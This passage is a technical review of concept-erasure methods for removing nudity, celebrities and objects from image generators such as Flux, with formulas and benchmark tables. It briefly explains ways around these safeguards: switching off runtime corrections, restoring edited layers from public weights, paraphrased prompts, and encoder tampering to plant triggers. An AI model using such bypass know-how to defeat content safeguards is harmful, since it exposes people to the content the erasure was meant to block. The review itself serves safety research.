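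The results for other concepts are weaker. Z-Erase lowered the CLIP score of 50 erased celebrities from 33.91 to 23.52, but the score of 50 preserved ones also fell, from 32.24 to 28.34. For ten ordinary objects, such as a church and a pizza, the score fell only from 24.7 to 23.1, while ESD-u reached 21.8. Jiang and colleagues measure erasure and preservation together by subtracting the erased score from the preserved score, and they report 7.4 for Z-Erase on objects. However, their preserved score of 28.9 and erased score of 23.1 differ by only 5.8, slightly less than ESD-u's 6.0. The unedited model would get 7.4 on the same measure.

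### Which loss removes and which protects

Jiang and colleagues trained Z-Image with different combinations of the three losses and repeated the nudity test.

| Losses used in training | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD loss | 206 | 29.65 | 29.86 |
| ESD loss and attention penalty | 148 | 30.04 | 29.12 |
| ESD loss and preservation loss | 235 | 26.42 | 31.28 |
| Attention penalty and preservation loss | 314 | 27.15 | 31.16 |
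| All three | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |

The ESD loss alone eliminates more than two thirds of the 649 detections, and leaving it out of the full method nearly doubles the number that remain. Adding the attention penalty removes another 58 detections without the preservation loss and 74 with it. Adding the preservation loss to the other two leaves 13 more detections but reverses nearly all the damage to FID.

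EraseAnything++ separates erasure from preservation less cleanly, because its contrastive loss is classed as a preservation loss but also removes the concept. In the celebrity test, the erased group scored 26.8 with the ESD loss and the simple preservation loss. Replacing the simple preservation loss with the contrastive loss lowered that score to 21.5, while the preserved group's score fell by only 1.7 points. The full method lowered the erased group's score to 20.1.

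Fan and colleagues then removed parts of the contrastive loss to test their effect on nudity erasure. Without synonyms, detections rose from 182 to 251, while FID hardly changed. Without the unrelated concepts, detections were nearly unchanged at 181, but FID worsened from 21.67 to 23.08. The synonyms therefore drive removal, and the unrelated concepts protect ordinary images. The choice of unrelated concepts also matters. Random nouns gave an FID of 22.68, while suggestions from even a small language model gave 22.26, presumably because they make sense in the prompt.

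### Training on whole sampling runs

ESD compares predictions at one randomly chosen denoising step. In *EraseFlow*, Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) argue that this ignores how the steps differ, since early steps leave many images possible and later ones mostly settle details. EraseFlow instead trains on a complete run from noise to image, called a trajectory.

First the model generates a trajectory from an anchor prompt, such as "fully dressed". Training then raises the probability that the model would follow the same trajectory if the prompt were "nudity". The objective comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce results with a probability proportional to a reward. For a safe trajectory $\hat{x}_T, \ldots, \hat{x}_0$ and a target concept $c$, the loss is

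$$\Big(\log Z + \sum_{t}\log p_\theta(\hat{x}_{t-1}\mid\hat{x}_t, c) - \log R - \sum_{t}\log q(\hat{x}_t\mid\hat{x}_{t-1})\Big)^2.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability of a denoising step under the edited model, $q$ is the probability of the corresponding step back towards noise, and $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward. The reward $R$ is the same constant for every anchor trajectory, so EraseFlow doesn't need a separate model to score images, which the edited model might learn to exploit.

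Kusumba and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches zero, the edited model generates the same distribution of images for "nudity" as the original generates for the anchor, "fully dressed". On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of I2P prompts that still produced nudity depended heavily on the anchor. It was 2.8% with "Fully dressed", 7% with "A person in complete clothing", 38% with "A red car" and 44% with "A model wearing lingerie".

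EraseFlow needs an adjustment for Flux because Flux's usual sampler is deterministic. Once the starting noise is fixed, each step has only one possible outcome, so there are no probabilities to raise. Kusumba and colleagues convert the sampler into an equivalent one with random steps and drop the term with $q$. On 142 I2P prompts, EraseFlow reduced the share of images with nudity from 36.66% to 16.90%, compared with 24.60% for EraseAnything and 33.09% for UCE. The CLIP score fell from 25.67 to 24.89. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, EraseFlow had cut the nudity rate from 93.66% to 2.80%, and Kusumba and colleagues list the smaller gain on flow-matching models as a limitation.

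Grebe and colleagues reproduced the result on Flux, where EraseFlow also cut nudity by about half on their larger set of prompts. But they found that the objective works differently from the theory. On Flux, $\log R$ is 25, while $\log Z$ starts near 0 and barely changes. The expression inside the square therefore stays negative, so normal training doesn't reach the point of zero loss described in the proof and instead keeps increasing the probability of the safe trajectory. When they artificially closed the gap between $\log R$ and $\log Z$, the model soon degenerated.

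They then simplified the objective in stages. If each random step follows a bell curve around the model's prediction, raising its probability means reducing a squared distance between velocities. EraseFlow then becomes approximately

$$\sum_t w_t\,\|v_\theta(\hat{x}_t, c) - v^*(\hat{x}_t, \hat{c})\|^2,$$

where $v^*$ is the frozen original model, $\hat{c}$ is the anchor prompt and $w_t$ is a weight for each step. This is close to the loss of Concept Ablation, applied along a whole trajectory instead of at single points. The simplified version left nudity in 8.49% of images on the I2P prompts, and the original left it in 9.77%, with a spread of 0.79 between runs. The GFlowNet machinery therefore seems unnecessary for erasure on Flux.

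### GEM: attraction and repulsion

GEM, the method that Grebe and colleagues built on this result, uses two distances. For the edited model's velocity under the target prompt, $d_{\text{pos}}$ is the distance to the original model's velocity for the anchor, and $d_{\text{neg}}$ is the distance to its velocity for the target. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = \max(0,\; d_{\text{pos}} - \eta\, d_{\text{neg}}).$$

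Training pulls the prediction towards the safe velocity and pushes it away from the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe velocity is 1.0 and the safe velocity is 0.7. The edited model initially predicts 1.0, so $d_{\text{pos}}$ is 0.3, $d_{\text{neg}}$ is 0 and the loss is 0.3. With $\eta$ at 1, the setting for nudity, the loss reaches 0 once the prediction is 0.85, halfway between the two velocities. If the prediction without text were 0.2, ESD's target at a strength of 1 would be −0.6, much further from the unsafe velocity.

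GEM also differs from ESD in which sampling steps it trains on. It samples a trajectory from the unsafe prompt and trains only on the first steps, ten for nudity and five for characters and celebrities, because these shape the outcome most. The network processes these steps in parallel, so one trajectory supplies several training signals, whereas ESD runs the sampler again for every update and uses only a single point.

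Grebe and colleagues tested the methods on Flux. The table's nudity figures are the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity. The FID column measures how far each edited model's ordinary output has shifted from that of unedited Flux, so its values can't be compared with the FID values above.

| Method | Nudity, I2P prompts | Nudity, simple prompts | FID from unedited Flux | Training time (min:s) |
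|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Flux | 20.20 | 77 | 0 | None |
| EraseAnything | 17.73 | 42 | 3.81 | Not measured |
| ESD | 17.62 | 56 | 4.12 | 32:26 |
| Concept Ablation | 12.43 | 53 | 8.12 | 35:14 |
| EraseFlow | 9.77 | 42 | 8.32 | 15:58 |
| GEM | 6.77 | 10 | 8.20 | 3:27 |

The three retraining methods that use an anchor removed more nudity on the I2P prompts than the two that use negative guidance, but they also shifted ordinary output about twice as far. The anchor alone may not explain the difference, because in a test by Fan and colleagues on Flux, both versions of Concept Ablation, which uses an anchor, left more nudity than ESD-u, which uses negative guidance. GEM's lead over EraseFlow is easier to interpret, since the two shift ordinary output by nearly the same amount.

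Gore remained difficult to erase. GEM eliminated it for simple prompts, but half of the varied prompts about blood still produced disturbing images with GEM, compared with 65% for EraseFlow and 74% for ESD.

When erasing a celebrity or cartoon character, the difficulty is preserving similar ones. All the methods removed Angela Merkel from Flux almost completely, but three other politicians remained recognisable in an average of 75% of images after GEM, 68% after ESD and only 17% after EraseFlow. On Stable Diffusion 3, EraseFlow removed the cartoon character Stitch from every image, but it also reduced the number of recognisable images, out of 100, from 100 to 17 for Naruto and from 99 to 13 for Snoopy. GEM left Stitch in 2 images, Naruto in 93 and Snoopy in 82. GEM did less well when Grebe and colleagues used it to erase Son Goku from Flux, as Naruto then remained recognisable in only 34%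 of images. Across three other characters in that test, an average of 95% of images remained recognisable after UCE, compared with 77% after GEM.

### Rewarding finished images

All the methods so far train the network to predict a specified velocity. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, where the only training signal is a reward for the finished image. It adapts GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several outputs for the same prompt. If four images receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation about 0.32. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of roughly 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. Training then makes the sampling paths behind the first two images more likely and those behind the last two less likely.

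For nudity, the reward combines the output of a nudity detector with the CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt with the nudity removed. Objects and styles have no detector, so their reward is the CLIP similarity alone. Unlike ESD, this method requires pairs of prompts with and without the concept.

A separate reward protects other concepts. It scores how well an image of an unrelated subject matches its prompt and subtracts a penalty if the image drifts from a stored reference picture. Each training batch uses one of the two rewards, chosen at random. Preservation batches become more frequent when a running average of the erasure reward rises above an upper threshold, and rarer when it falls below a lower one. Z-Erase also adjusts a weight to balance the two goals, but it does so based on the damage to preservation rather than the progress of erasure.

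The experiments used Flux Schnell, a version of Flux distilled for few-step generation, with 12 sampling steps. After object erasure with FlowErase-RL, the target object still appeared in 0.77% of images, and other objects appeared in 98.1%. ESD left the target in 54.78% and other objects in 55.42%, so it erased both about equally. EraseAnything left the target in 78.98%. FlowErase-RL also removed the most nudity of the methods tested, including under adversarial prompts.

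The preservation scores need more caution. After nudity erasure, the CLIP score on ordinary captions rose from 31.33 for the unedited model to 32.57. Training directly rewards CLIP similarity, so the rise isn't independent evidence that the pictures improved. FID, which wasn't part of the reward, improved slightly after nudity erasure, from 21.98 to 21.27, but worsened from 43.55 to 46.09 after object erasure.

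### Several concepts at once

A developer may need to remove hundreds of artists or celebrities from a model. *FlowErase-OPD* is meant for erasing several concepts together, while EraseAnything++ and Z-Erase train one LoRA per concept and average them. Jiang and colleagues average the LoRAs because adding them at full strength tends to damage the model's general abilities. With ten concepts, each LoRA acts at a tenth of its trained strength, and the evidence that this is enough consists of sample images for a handful of concepts.

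Kusumba and colleagues measured how EraseFlow scales with the number of concepts erased, though only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After they erased one celebrity, a classifier still recognised the person in 1.4% of images. The rate was 28% with five celebrities and 65.6% with 100, compared with 0 for MACE, which was designed to erase large numbers of concepts. EraseFlow did better with artistic styles, which differ from one another more than faces do.

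## Can a concept be removed by formula instead of by training?

Formulas can remove a single object from Flux almost completely without gradient training. Some formulas change the weights once, as UCE does. Others leave the weights unchanged and correct the computation each time the model generates an image. In their developers' tests, these runtime corrections left between a quarter and a third of the original nudity detections. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the corrections.

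### Double Projections

UCE fits one matrix to two demands, removal and preservation, and least squares tolerates some error on each. Zhang and colleagues designed Double Projections to make preservation a strict condition instead. The method has two steps:

1. The first projection chooses a replacement. The user lists some safe concepts, and the formula finds the mixture of their embeddings that lies closest to the target's embedding $c$. This mixture is $c^*$.
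2. The second projection splits $c$ into a part that the preserved concepts' embeddings can build between them and a remainder $c_\perp$ that they can't. The edit responds only to the remainder.

The new matrix is

$$W = W^{\text{old}} + \frac{W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)\,c_\perp^T}{\|c_\perp\|^2}.$$

For a preserved embedding $p$, the product $c_\perp^T p$ is zero, so the output for $p$ stays the same. For the target embedding $c$, the product $c_\perp^T c$ equals $\|c_\perp\|^2$, so the output for $c$ becomes exactly the replacement's output.

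Suppose the preserved concept is (1, 0) and the target is (1, 1), so the remainder is (0, 1). Double Projections moves the target's output all the way to its replacement and leaves the preserved concept's output unchanged. UCE, with an extra term of weight 1 that keeps the new matrix close to the old one, moves the target's output only 60% of the way and shifts the preserved concept's output by 20% of the target's full distance to its replacement.

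The guarantee covers only the listed concepts and mixtures of them. If the target is itself such a mixture, there is no remainder and the formula can't remove it. A small remainder is also a problem, because the formula divides by its squared length, which makes the edit large. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the main directions of the preserved set, which leaves more room for the edit but makes preservation approximate.

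The method slightly degraded even the listed concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it edits the cross-attention keys and values. Accuracy on other objects fell by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for UCE. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the text encoder, which adds each word's position to its vector and mixes in information from neighbouring words, so the vector for "church" in a sentence differs from the one the formula protected.

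On Flux, Zhang and colleagues edit the embedding layers, where they say position and context cannot yet interfere. Double Projections removed the targets far more thoroughly than UCE and lost only 0.6 points on other objects, against 2.2 for UCE. It also did better at preserving objects missing from the preservation list. When they erased the cassette player, accuracy on seven such categories fell by an average of 0.4 points with Double Projections and 4.4 with UCE.

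Some of UCE's deficit may come from its code, which edits only the last word of a phrase. Replacing "ball" with "sphere" turns "golf ball" into "golf sphere", and Stable Diffusion still draws a golf ball. That can't explain why UCE also failed on "church", which is a single word.

The main comparison gave both methods the same single anchor for each object, so it tests only the second projection. In a separate test on Flux, Zhang and colleagues erased "church" with "factory" as the only safe concept, and 12% of images still showed a church. Adding "tower" as a second safe concept reduced this to 3%. The edit takes a few seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

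### Orthogonal Concept Erasure

Double Projections adds a correction to the old weights. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them.

A small experiment on the U-Net's key and value matrices motivates this choice. Halving all the weights barely affected pictures of a cat. Rotating the whole layer slightly changed what the model drew, while rotating each column separately ruined the image. Sun and colleagues infer that direction carries a concept's meaning and that the angles between columns sustain the model's general ability. The experiment uses only one concept, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

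Let $A$ hold the layer's current outputs for the target and preserved concepts. Let $B$ hold the desired outputs, which are the anchor's output for each target and the current output for each preserved concept. The best rotation $P$ minimises $\|PA - B\|^2$, a classical problem with a direct solution. If the singular value decomposition of $BA^T$ is $U\Sigma V^T$, then $P = UV^T$. In a space with many dimensions, a rotation can turn one plane and leave every direction perpendicular to it unchanged, so removing one concept need not disturb all the others. But $P$ is again only a best fit, whereas Double Projections preserves listed concepts exactly.

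Matching each of several targets to its own anchor creates conflicting requirements, so Sun and colleagues treat the targets as one subspace and rotate it away from directions that the anchors don't share. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they erased 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds. A face classifier then recognised the erased people in 3.4% of images and 100 other celebrities in 94.4%. It recognised the erased people in 58.7% of images after UCE, which took 2.1 seconds, and in 8.0% after MACE, which took half an hour.

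For Flux.1 dev, an openly downloadable version of Flux, Sun and colleagues also edit embedding layers. In their examples, Mickey Mouse disappears while Pikachu and Snoopy remain, and Van Gogh's style disappears while Monet's and Picasso's remain. They show similar examples for Elon Musk and nudity.

### Differential Vector Erasure

The sampler of a flow-matching model can also correct the predicted velocity at each step before using it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, a different group from the one behind Double Projections, run the model three times per step: with the user's prompt, with the target concept and with an anchor. For nudity, the anchor is "dressed". The method takes the difference between two of the velocities,

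$$\Delta v = v_{\text{anchor}} - v_{\text{target}},$$

and measures how far the user's velocity points along it:

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{user}} \cdot \Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}.$$

A strongly negative $s$ means that the image is heading towards the target. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, which is zero or negative, the sampler uses

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{user}} + \gamma(\tau - s)\frac{\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|},$$

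where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Otherwise it leaves the velocity alone. All velocities here point from noise towards the image.

In two dimensions, let the anchor's velocity be (2, 1) and the target's (2, −1). Their difference is (0, 2), so the correction affects only the second coordinate. A prompt for a naked woman might give a velocity of (3, −1), for which $s = -1$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, the correction adds (0, 1), and the result is (3, 0). The first coordinate, which might encode the beach behind the woman, doesn't change. A prompt for a dressed woman that gives (3, 1) has $s = 1$ and isn't corrected. Raising $\gamma$ to 3 would move the first prompt's velocity past neutral to (3, 2), on the anchor's side.

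The test works best when the anchor's and target's velocities have similar lengths. If they were (2, 3) and (2, 1), the difference would still be (0, 2), but the target prompt itself would score +1 and escape correction.

Selectivity matters a great deal in practice. Zhang and colleagues varied the settings on Flux and counted nudity detections on the full I2P set:

| Setting | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
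|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Flux | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| Always correct, $\gamma = 2$ | 22 | 41.54 | 24.83 |
| Correct if $s < 0$, $\gamma = 2$ | 155 | 21.91 | 30.18 |
| Correct if $s < 0$, $\gamma = 3$ | 52 | 23.66 | 28.60 |
| Correct if $s < -15$, $\gamma = 3$ | 146 | 21.70 | 30.04 |

They chose the last setting, which removes less of the concept to protect ordinary images. It still had fewer detections than EraseAnything, which had 199. The gap was wider on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, where nudity appeared in 5% to 16% of images, depending on the prompt set, compared with 59% to 67% for EraseAnything.

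Many image generators let the user type a negative prompt, which steers the image away from whatever it names. This did nearly as well on I2P, with 163 detections. But the objects it was meant to erase were still recognisable in 82.9% of images, compared with 3.3% for Differential Vector Erasure. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a short prompt names the same object as the negative prompt, the two predictions are almost equal, so the difference between them provides little steering.

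For several concepts, the method computes each correction from the user's original velocity and adds them up. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 sets of three objects, with these average results:

| Method on Flux | Erased objects still recognised (%) | Other objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 2.1 | 59.3 |
| ESD | 23.9 | 67.2 |
| EraseAnything | 23.1 | 55.6 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 3.5 | 71.7 |

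Differential Vector Erasure has the best average preservation, but results vary widely between sets of erased objects. In five of the 12 sets, at least one of the three other methods preserved the remaining objects better, and in two of those five, all three did. After erasing the cassette player, chain saw and French horn, Differential Vector Erasure kept 61% of other objects recognisable, compared with 84% for ESD, 77% for Concept Ablation and 71% for EraseAnything. After erasing the English springer, cassette player and chain saw, it kept 73%, compared with 87% for ESD.

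All three sets that contain the chain saw are among the five, possibly because the corrections overlap. Adding two that point the same way pushes the image twice as far. Some gaps are too small to matter, because the tests use only 20 images per object. Still, the share of other objects that stayed recognisable fell by nearly 15 points, from 86.3%, when the method erased three objects at a time instead of one.

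The extra runs of the network triple the time per image, from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps cuts this to 8.56 seconds, with 212 nudity detections. Precomputing the difference vectors from two sample prompts removes almost all the delay but raises detections to 226 and FID to 25.27.

### Uni-AdaVD and the role of attention values

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, intervene earlier, inside the attention layers. They first tested which part of joint attention carries a concept's identity by swapping the keys between a cat prompt and a dog prompt in Flux. The pictures changed little. When they swapped the values instead, the cat became a dog and the dog became a cat.

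This fits the roles of keys and values in attention, and it suggests a weakness in EraseAnything, which does not change the weights that produce the values.

Uni-AdaVD removes the target's direction from the value of each text token. If $v$ is the token's value and $\hat{v}$ is the target's, the new value is

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \delta\,\frac{\hat{v}\cdot v}{\hat{v}\cdot\hat{v}}\,\hat{v}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, erasing the target (1, 0) from the value (3, 1) leaves (0, 1), so the part along the target disappears and the rest stays. The factor $\delta$ grows with the similarity between $v$ and $\hat{v}$, which spares tokens that have little to do with the target. Each layer has its own similarity threshold. On Flux, the method acts only in the dual-stream blocks, where text values are still separate from image values, and only during the first 6 of 30 steps. Starting after those steps didn't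 reliably remove the concept.

Zhou and colleagues tested the choice of location by erasing Snoopy from Flux. A lower CLIP score means the images look less like Snoopy, and a lower FID means less change to pictures of dogs.

| What the method edits | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.08 | None |
| Text keys | 27.14 | 23.48 |
| Text values | 20.10 | 9.25 |
| Text keys and values | 19.95 | 78.22 |
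| Image values | 23.92 | 161.63 |

Editing the keys as well as the values hardly improved removal and did far more damage.

Uni-AdaVD reduced nudity detections on Flux from 460 to 146. EraseAnything reduced them further, to 126, but changed ordinary images more, with an FID of 30.62 compared with 24.23 for Uni-AdaVD. The pattern was similar on Stable Diffusion 3, where 60 detections remained after Uni-AdaVD and 40 after EraseAnything. Differential Vector Erasure also left 146 detections on Flux, but it started from 605, so the matching totals don't mean the two methods are equally effective.

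### Mosaic: several concepts in one picture

The tests with three objects checked one object per image. *MOSAIC* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) examines scenes that contain several unwanted concepts at once, such as Mario beside a polar bear. Its method, Mosaic, trains a LoRA for each concept, with losses like those of EraseAnything, and then combines the LoRAs without further training.

At each step, Mosaic runs the original model and one erased model per concept. It then does the following:

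1. For each concept, it measures the distance between the original and erased velocities at every location. Ko and colleagues found that, in the early and middle steps, these distances are largest where the concept appears.
2. It rescales each map of distances to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by the concept's share of the total distance at that location.
3. Where the result passes a threshold, it uses the erased model's velocity. Everywhere else it keeps the original velocity.

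Suppose the distance at one patch is 4 for Mario and 1 for the polar bear, so Mario's share is 0.8. If Mario's rescaled value is 0.9, multiplying the two gives 0.72. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the patch takes its velocity from the model without Mario.

Ko and colleagues generated test prompts with a language model and kept those for which Flux drew every named concept. Mosaic clearly outperformed MACE and EraseAnything, but it still failed often. For scenes with two characters, its success rate was 55%, compared with 29% for MACE and 4% for EraseAnything. For scenes with a character and an object, the rates were 34%, 21% and 3%. Mosaic needs about 2.55 times the usual computation with two concepts and blending in the first 21 of 28 steps.

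### Runtime correction or weight edit

A runtime correction is part of the program that runs the model, so anyone who holds the weights can switch it off by using the ordinary sampler. The ordinary sampler skips Differential Vector Erasure's correction, Uni-AdaVD's change to the values and Mosaic's blending. Sun and colleagues describe inference-time methods as "vulnerable to bypassing".

This matters less for a company that keeps its weights private and sells access to the model, because users can't change the program. Such a company can add or drop a concept without producing a new model, but the correction slows down every image. Differential Vector Erasure adds about 11 seconds per image, so on comparable hardware the added time would equal GEM's three and a half minutes of training after about 19 images.

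A weight edit adds no overhead at generation time, and because it is stored in the model's weights, the ordinary sampler runs the edited version. Undoing the edit directly requires the original weights. Flux's original weights are already public, and Double Projections and Orthogonal Concept Erasure edit only embedding layers in Flux, so a user could restore the model by copying those layers back. Users can't do this if the developer edits a model before its first release and never publishes the original.

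## Do large text encoders make erasure harder?

Newer generators use larger text encoders, and an edit tied to one word or one encoder can miss some of the prompt information that affects the image. It is unknown whether encoder size itself makes erasure harder, because no published experiment seems to change only the encoder and then measure erasure. Concepts can also be erased in the encoder. One method that retrains it blocked most adversarial prompts for nudity in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but anyone who has the weights can replace an edited encoder with an unedited copy.

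### From CLIP to language models

Stable Diffusion 1 uses a single CLIP text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP encoders and T5, and joins their token vectors into one sequence, as *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) describes. Flux sends only T5's token vectors into joint attention. Its CLIP encoder supplies a pooled vector that summarizes the whole prompt and is used to scale and shift features inside the network.

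CLIP's text encoder was trained alongside an image encoder on hundreds of millions of captioned images, while T5 was trained on text alone, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025). A CLIP token takes in information only from earlier tokens, whereas a T5 token takes it in from the whole prompt. In "a nude woman in a forest", both encoders mix "nude" into the vectors for "woman" and "forest", but only T5 also mixes it into the vector for the opening "a".

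Some recent generators use a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, as their text encoder. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, and the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for this choice: the model's language and visual representations are already aligned, it remains good at language, and it accepts images, which makes image editing possible. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, a newer model of the same family, and keeps it frozen (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). LongCat-Image copies Flux's transformer design but uses Qwen2.5-VL as its only text encoder. Its developers also stopped feeding a text summary into the scale-and-shift step because doing so hardly improved the results (*LongCat-Image Technical Report*, 2025).

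### Why a richer encoder might protect a concept

If the encoder spreads a concept over many tokens, an edit to one token leaves the rest in place. Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect by setting the attention values of some tokens to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the descriptive words removed Snoopy. Zeroing the end-of-text tokens, which follow the prompt and collect information from all of it, worked better for nudity. In Flux, neither choice reliably removed the concept. Flux's T5 encoder may not be the cause, though, because the text tokens also exchange information inside the generator.

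Uni-AdaVD builds its target vector differently for each encoder. In CLIP, it uses the last token of the name for a named character, and for nudity it averages the vectors from the last word to the end-of-text token. In T5, it averages the vectors for all the words in the phrase. On Flux, Uni-AdaVD left 146 nudity detections, compared with 291 for AdaVD, an earlier version designed for CLIP. But it reduced detections by a larger proportion on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has no T5, from 95 to 26. Uni-AdaVD also adjusts its strength layer by layer, so better handling of T5 can't explain the whole gain.

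Fan and colleagues object to T5 for other reasons. They compared its vector for "nude" with those of more than 30,000 words and found that the closest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". A method that picks related words by vector similarity would therefore pick the wrong ones. T5's output for a prompt also contains about 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's, so searching for adversarial prompts during training takes a lot of computation. Both problems concern the choice of training examples, and EraseAnything avoids the first because it doesn't choose its words by vector similarity.

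Paraphrase is a more general problem, and it already affects models with one CLIP encoder. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) erased 79 everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and then used prompts that described each object without naming it, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail for a dog. After erasure with MACE, the object appeared in 1.4% of images when the prompt named it and in 29.5% when the prompt described it at length. With UCE, the figures were 17.4% and 26.2%.

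A better text encoder could make paraphrased prompts more effective at getting around erasure for concepts that Stable Diffusion can't yet draw from a description. The unedited model drew a recognisable celebrity from only 7.5% of long descriptions, so erasure had little to block. Wei and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, which leaves this possibility open.

A generator with several encoders may also receive the concept through an unedited one. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) altered different combinations of Stable Diffusion 3's encoders to implant hidden triggers. The smallest combination that worked depended on what the trigger was meant to change. They also cite an earlier attack on Flux in which altering a single encoder, such as T5, could turn a dog into a cat.

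Isolating the encoder's effect on erasure would require training the same generator with two different encoders and applying the same erasure method to both. The closest comparison is in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, which examines CLIP and T5 tokens within the same Stable Diffusion 3 models. Attention to CLIP tokens was concentrated in specific regions, while attention to T5 tokens was more spread out. For example, T5 attention for "blue sky" extended to the blue ocean. However, this comparison used attention maps and didn't test erasure.

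An encoder's size alone may also be a poor predictor of how much of a prompt affects the image. The survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) cites research in which smaller encoders replaced large ones with little loss. It also reports that generators often fail to use all the context in the text vectors they receive.

### HiRM: editing the first block of CLIP

Every text prompt passes through the encoder, which makes it an obvious place to intervene. Earlier studies had traced visual attributes such as style to the first transformer block of CLIP, whereas in the U-Net they were spread over many layers. HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection), the method in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, trains only that first block but measures its loss at the last one:

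$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t - c\,r_t\|^2.$$

Here $h_t$ is the last block's vector for token $t$ of a prompt containing the target, $T$ is the number of tokens, $r_t$ is a random direction and $c$ sets the length of the vector that training aims for. Training pushes the concept's final representation towards something meaningless. A second version pushes it towards a meaningful replacement, such as the vectors for "painting" when the target is Van Gogh. For nudity, this version takes the difference between the representations of prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", and subtracts it from the representation of a nudity prompt.

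HiRM trains the first block but applies its loss at the last block. This separation matters because the first block holds basic features that many concepts share. Applying the random-direction loss to the first block's own output reduced nudity on 931 I2P prompts from 24.81% to 0.75%, but also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 0.310 to 0.187. With the loss at the last block, nudity on the full I2P set fell from 17.80% to 0.96%, while the CLIP score fell only from 0.315 to 0.304.

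Flux also contains a CLIP encoder, so the developers swapped in the edited one without further training and left T5 unchanged. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity. MMA and Ring-A-Bell both supply adversarial prompts, and the Ring-A-Bell column covers its set of shortest prompts.

| Method on Flux | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.42 | 25.40 | 4.49 |
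| HiRM | 37.89 | 9.70 | 3.23 |
| ESD | 41.05 | 7.10 | 2.93 |
| ESD and HiRM | 12.63 | 3.30 | 2.51 |
| EraseAnything | 29.47 | 6.60 | 2.64 |
| EraseAnything and HiRM | 3.16 | 2.50 | 1.57 |
| Concept Ablation | 11.58 | 3.20 | 1.83 |
| Concept Ablation and HiRM | 3.16 | 4.40 | 1.11 |

The same kind of edit that removed 95% of nudity on I2P in Stable Diffusion 1.4 removed only 28% in Flux. T5 is the likely reason, since it still passes on the full prompt, word by word. Flux also produced much less nudity before the edit, so the detector's false positives may make up more of what remains. HiRM did better against the adversarial prompts, perhaps because attackers had optimised them against CLIP.

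HiRM is more useful in Flux when combined with a generator edit. Adding it lowered every figure for ESD and EraseAnything and all but one for Concept Ablation, while the CLIP score on ordinary captions changed by at most 0.001. The combination wouldn't work in a model like LongCat-Image, which has no CLIP encoder to replace.

### TEA: making two kinds of prompt indistinguishable

TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) can edit T5 as well as CLIP. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, start with pairs of prompts that a language model wrote, such as "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden". For nudity they use 50 target prompts with five anchors each. The generator stays frozen, and training alternates between two networks:

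1. The current encoder turns both prompts into token vectors.
2. A small network called a discriminator learns to tell which vectors came from the target prompt.
3. The encoder changes so that the discriminator mistakes target vectors for anchor vectors. A preservation loss keeps the anchor vectors close to those of the original encoder.

If the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that the vector for "garden" came from the topless prompt, that token adds −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, to the encoder's loss. At 50%, which is no better than chance, the token adds about 0.7.

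The reasoning behind TEA is that a frozen generator can't treat two prompts differently if their vectors look the same. Farashah and colleagues express this as a bound:

$$R_{\text{target}} \le R_{\text{anchor}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d.$$

$R$ is the probability that a target or anchor prompt produces the concept. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups of vectors that any classifier in a chosen family flags. Suppose anchor prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 30% of target prompts and 20% of anchor prompts. Target prompts can then produce nudity at most 11% of the time.

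In practice the bound guarantees less than it seems to. It requires the best classifier in the family, while TEA trains a small discriminator that processes one token at a time. It also applies to an average over a given set of target prompts, and an attacker can search for prompts outside that set.

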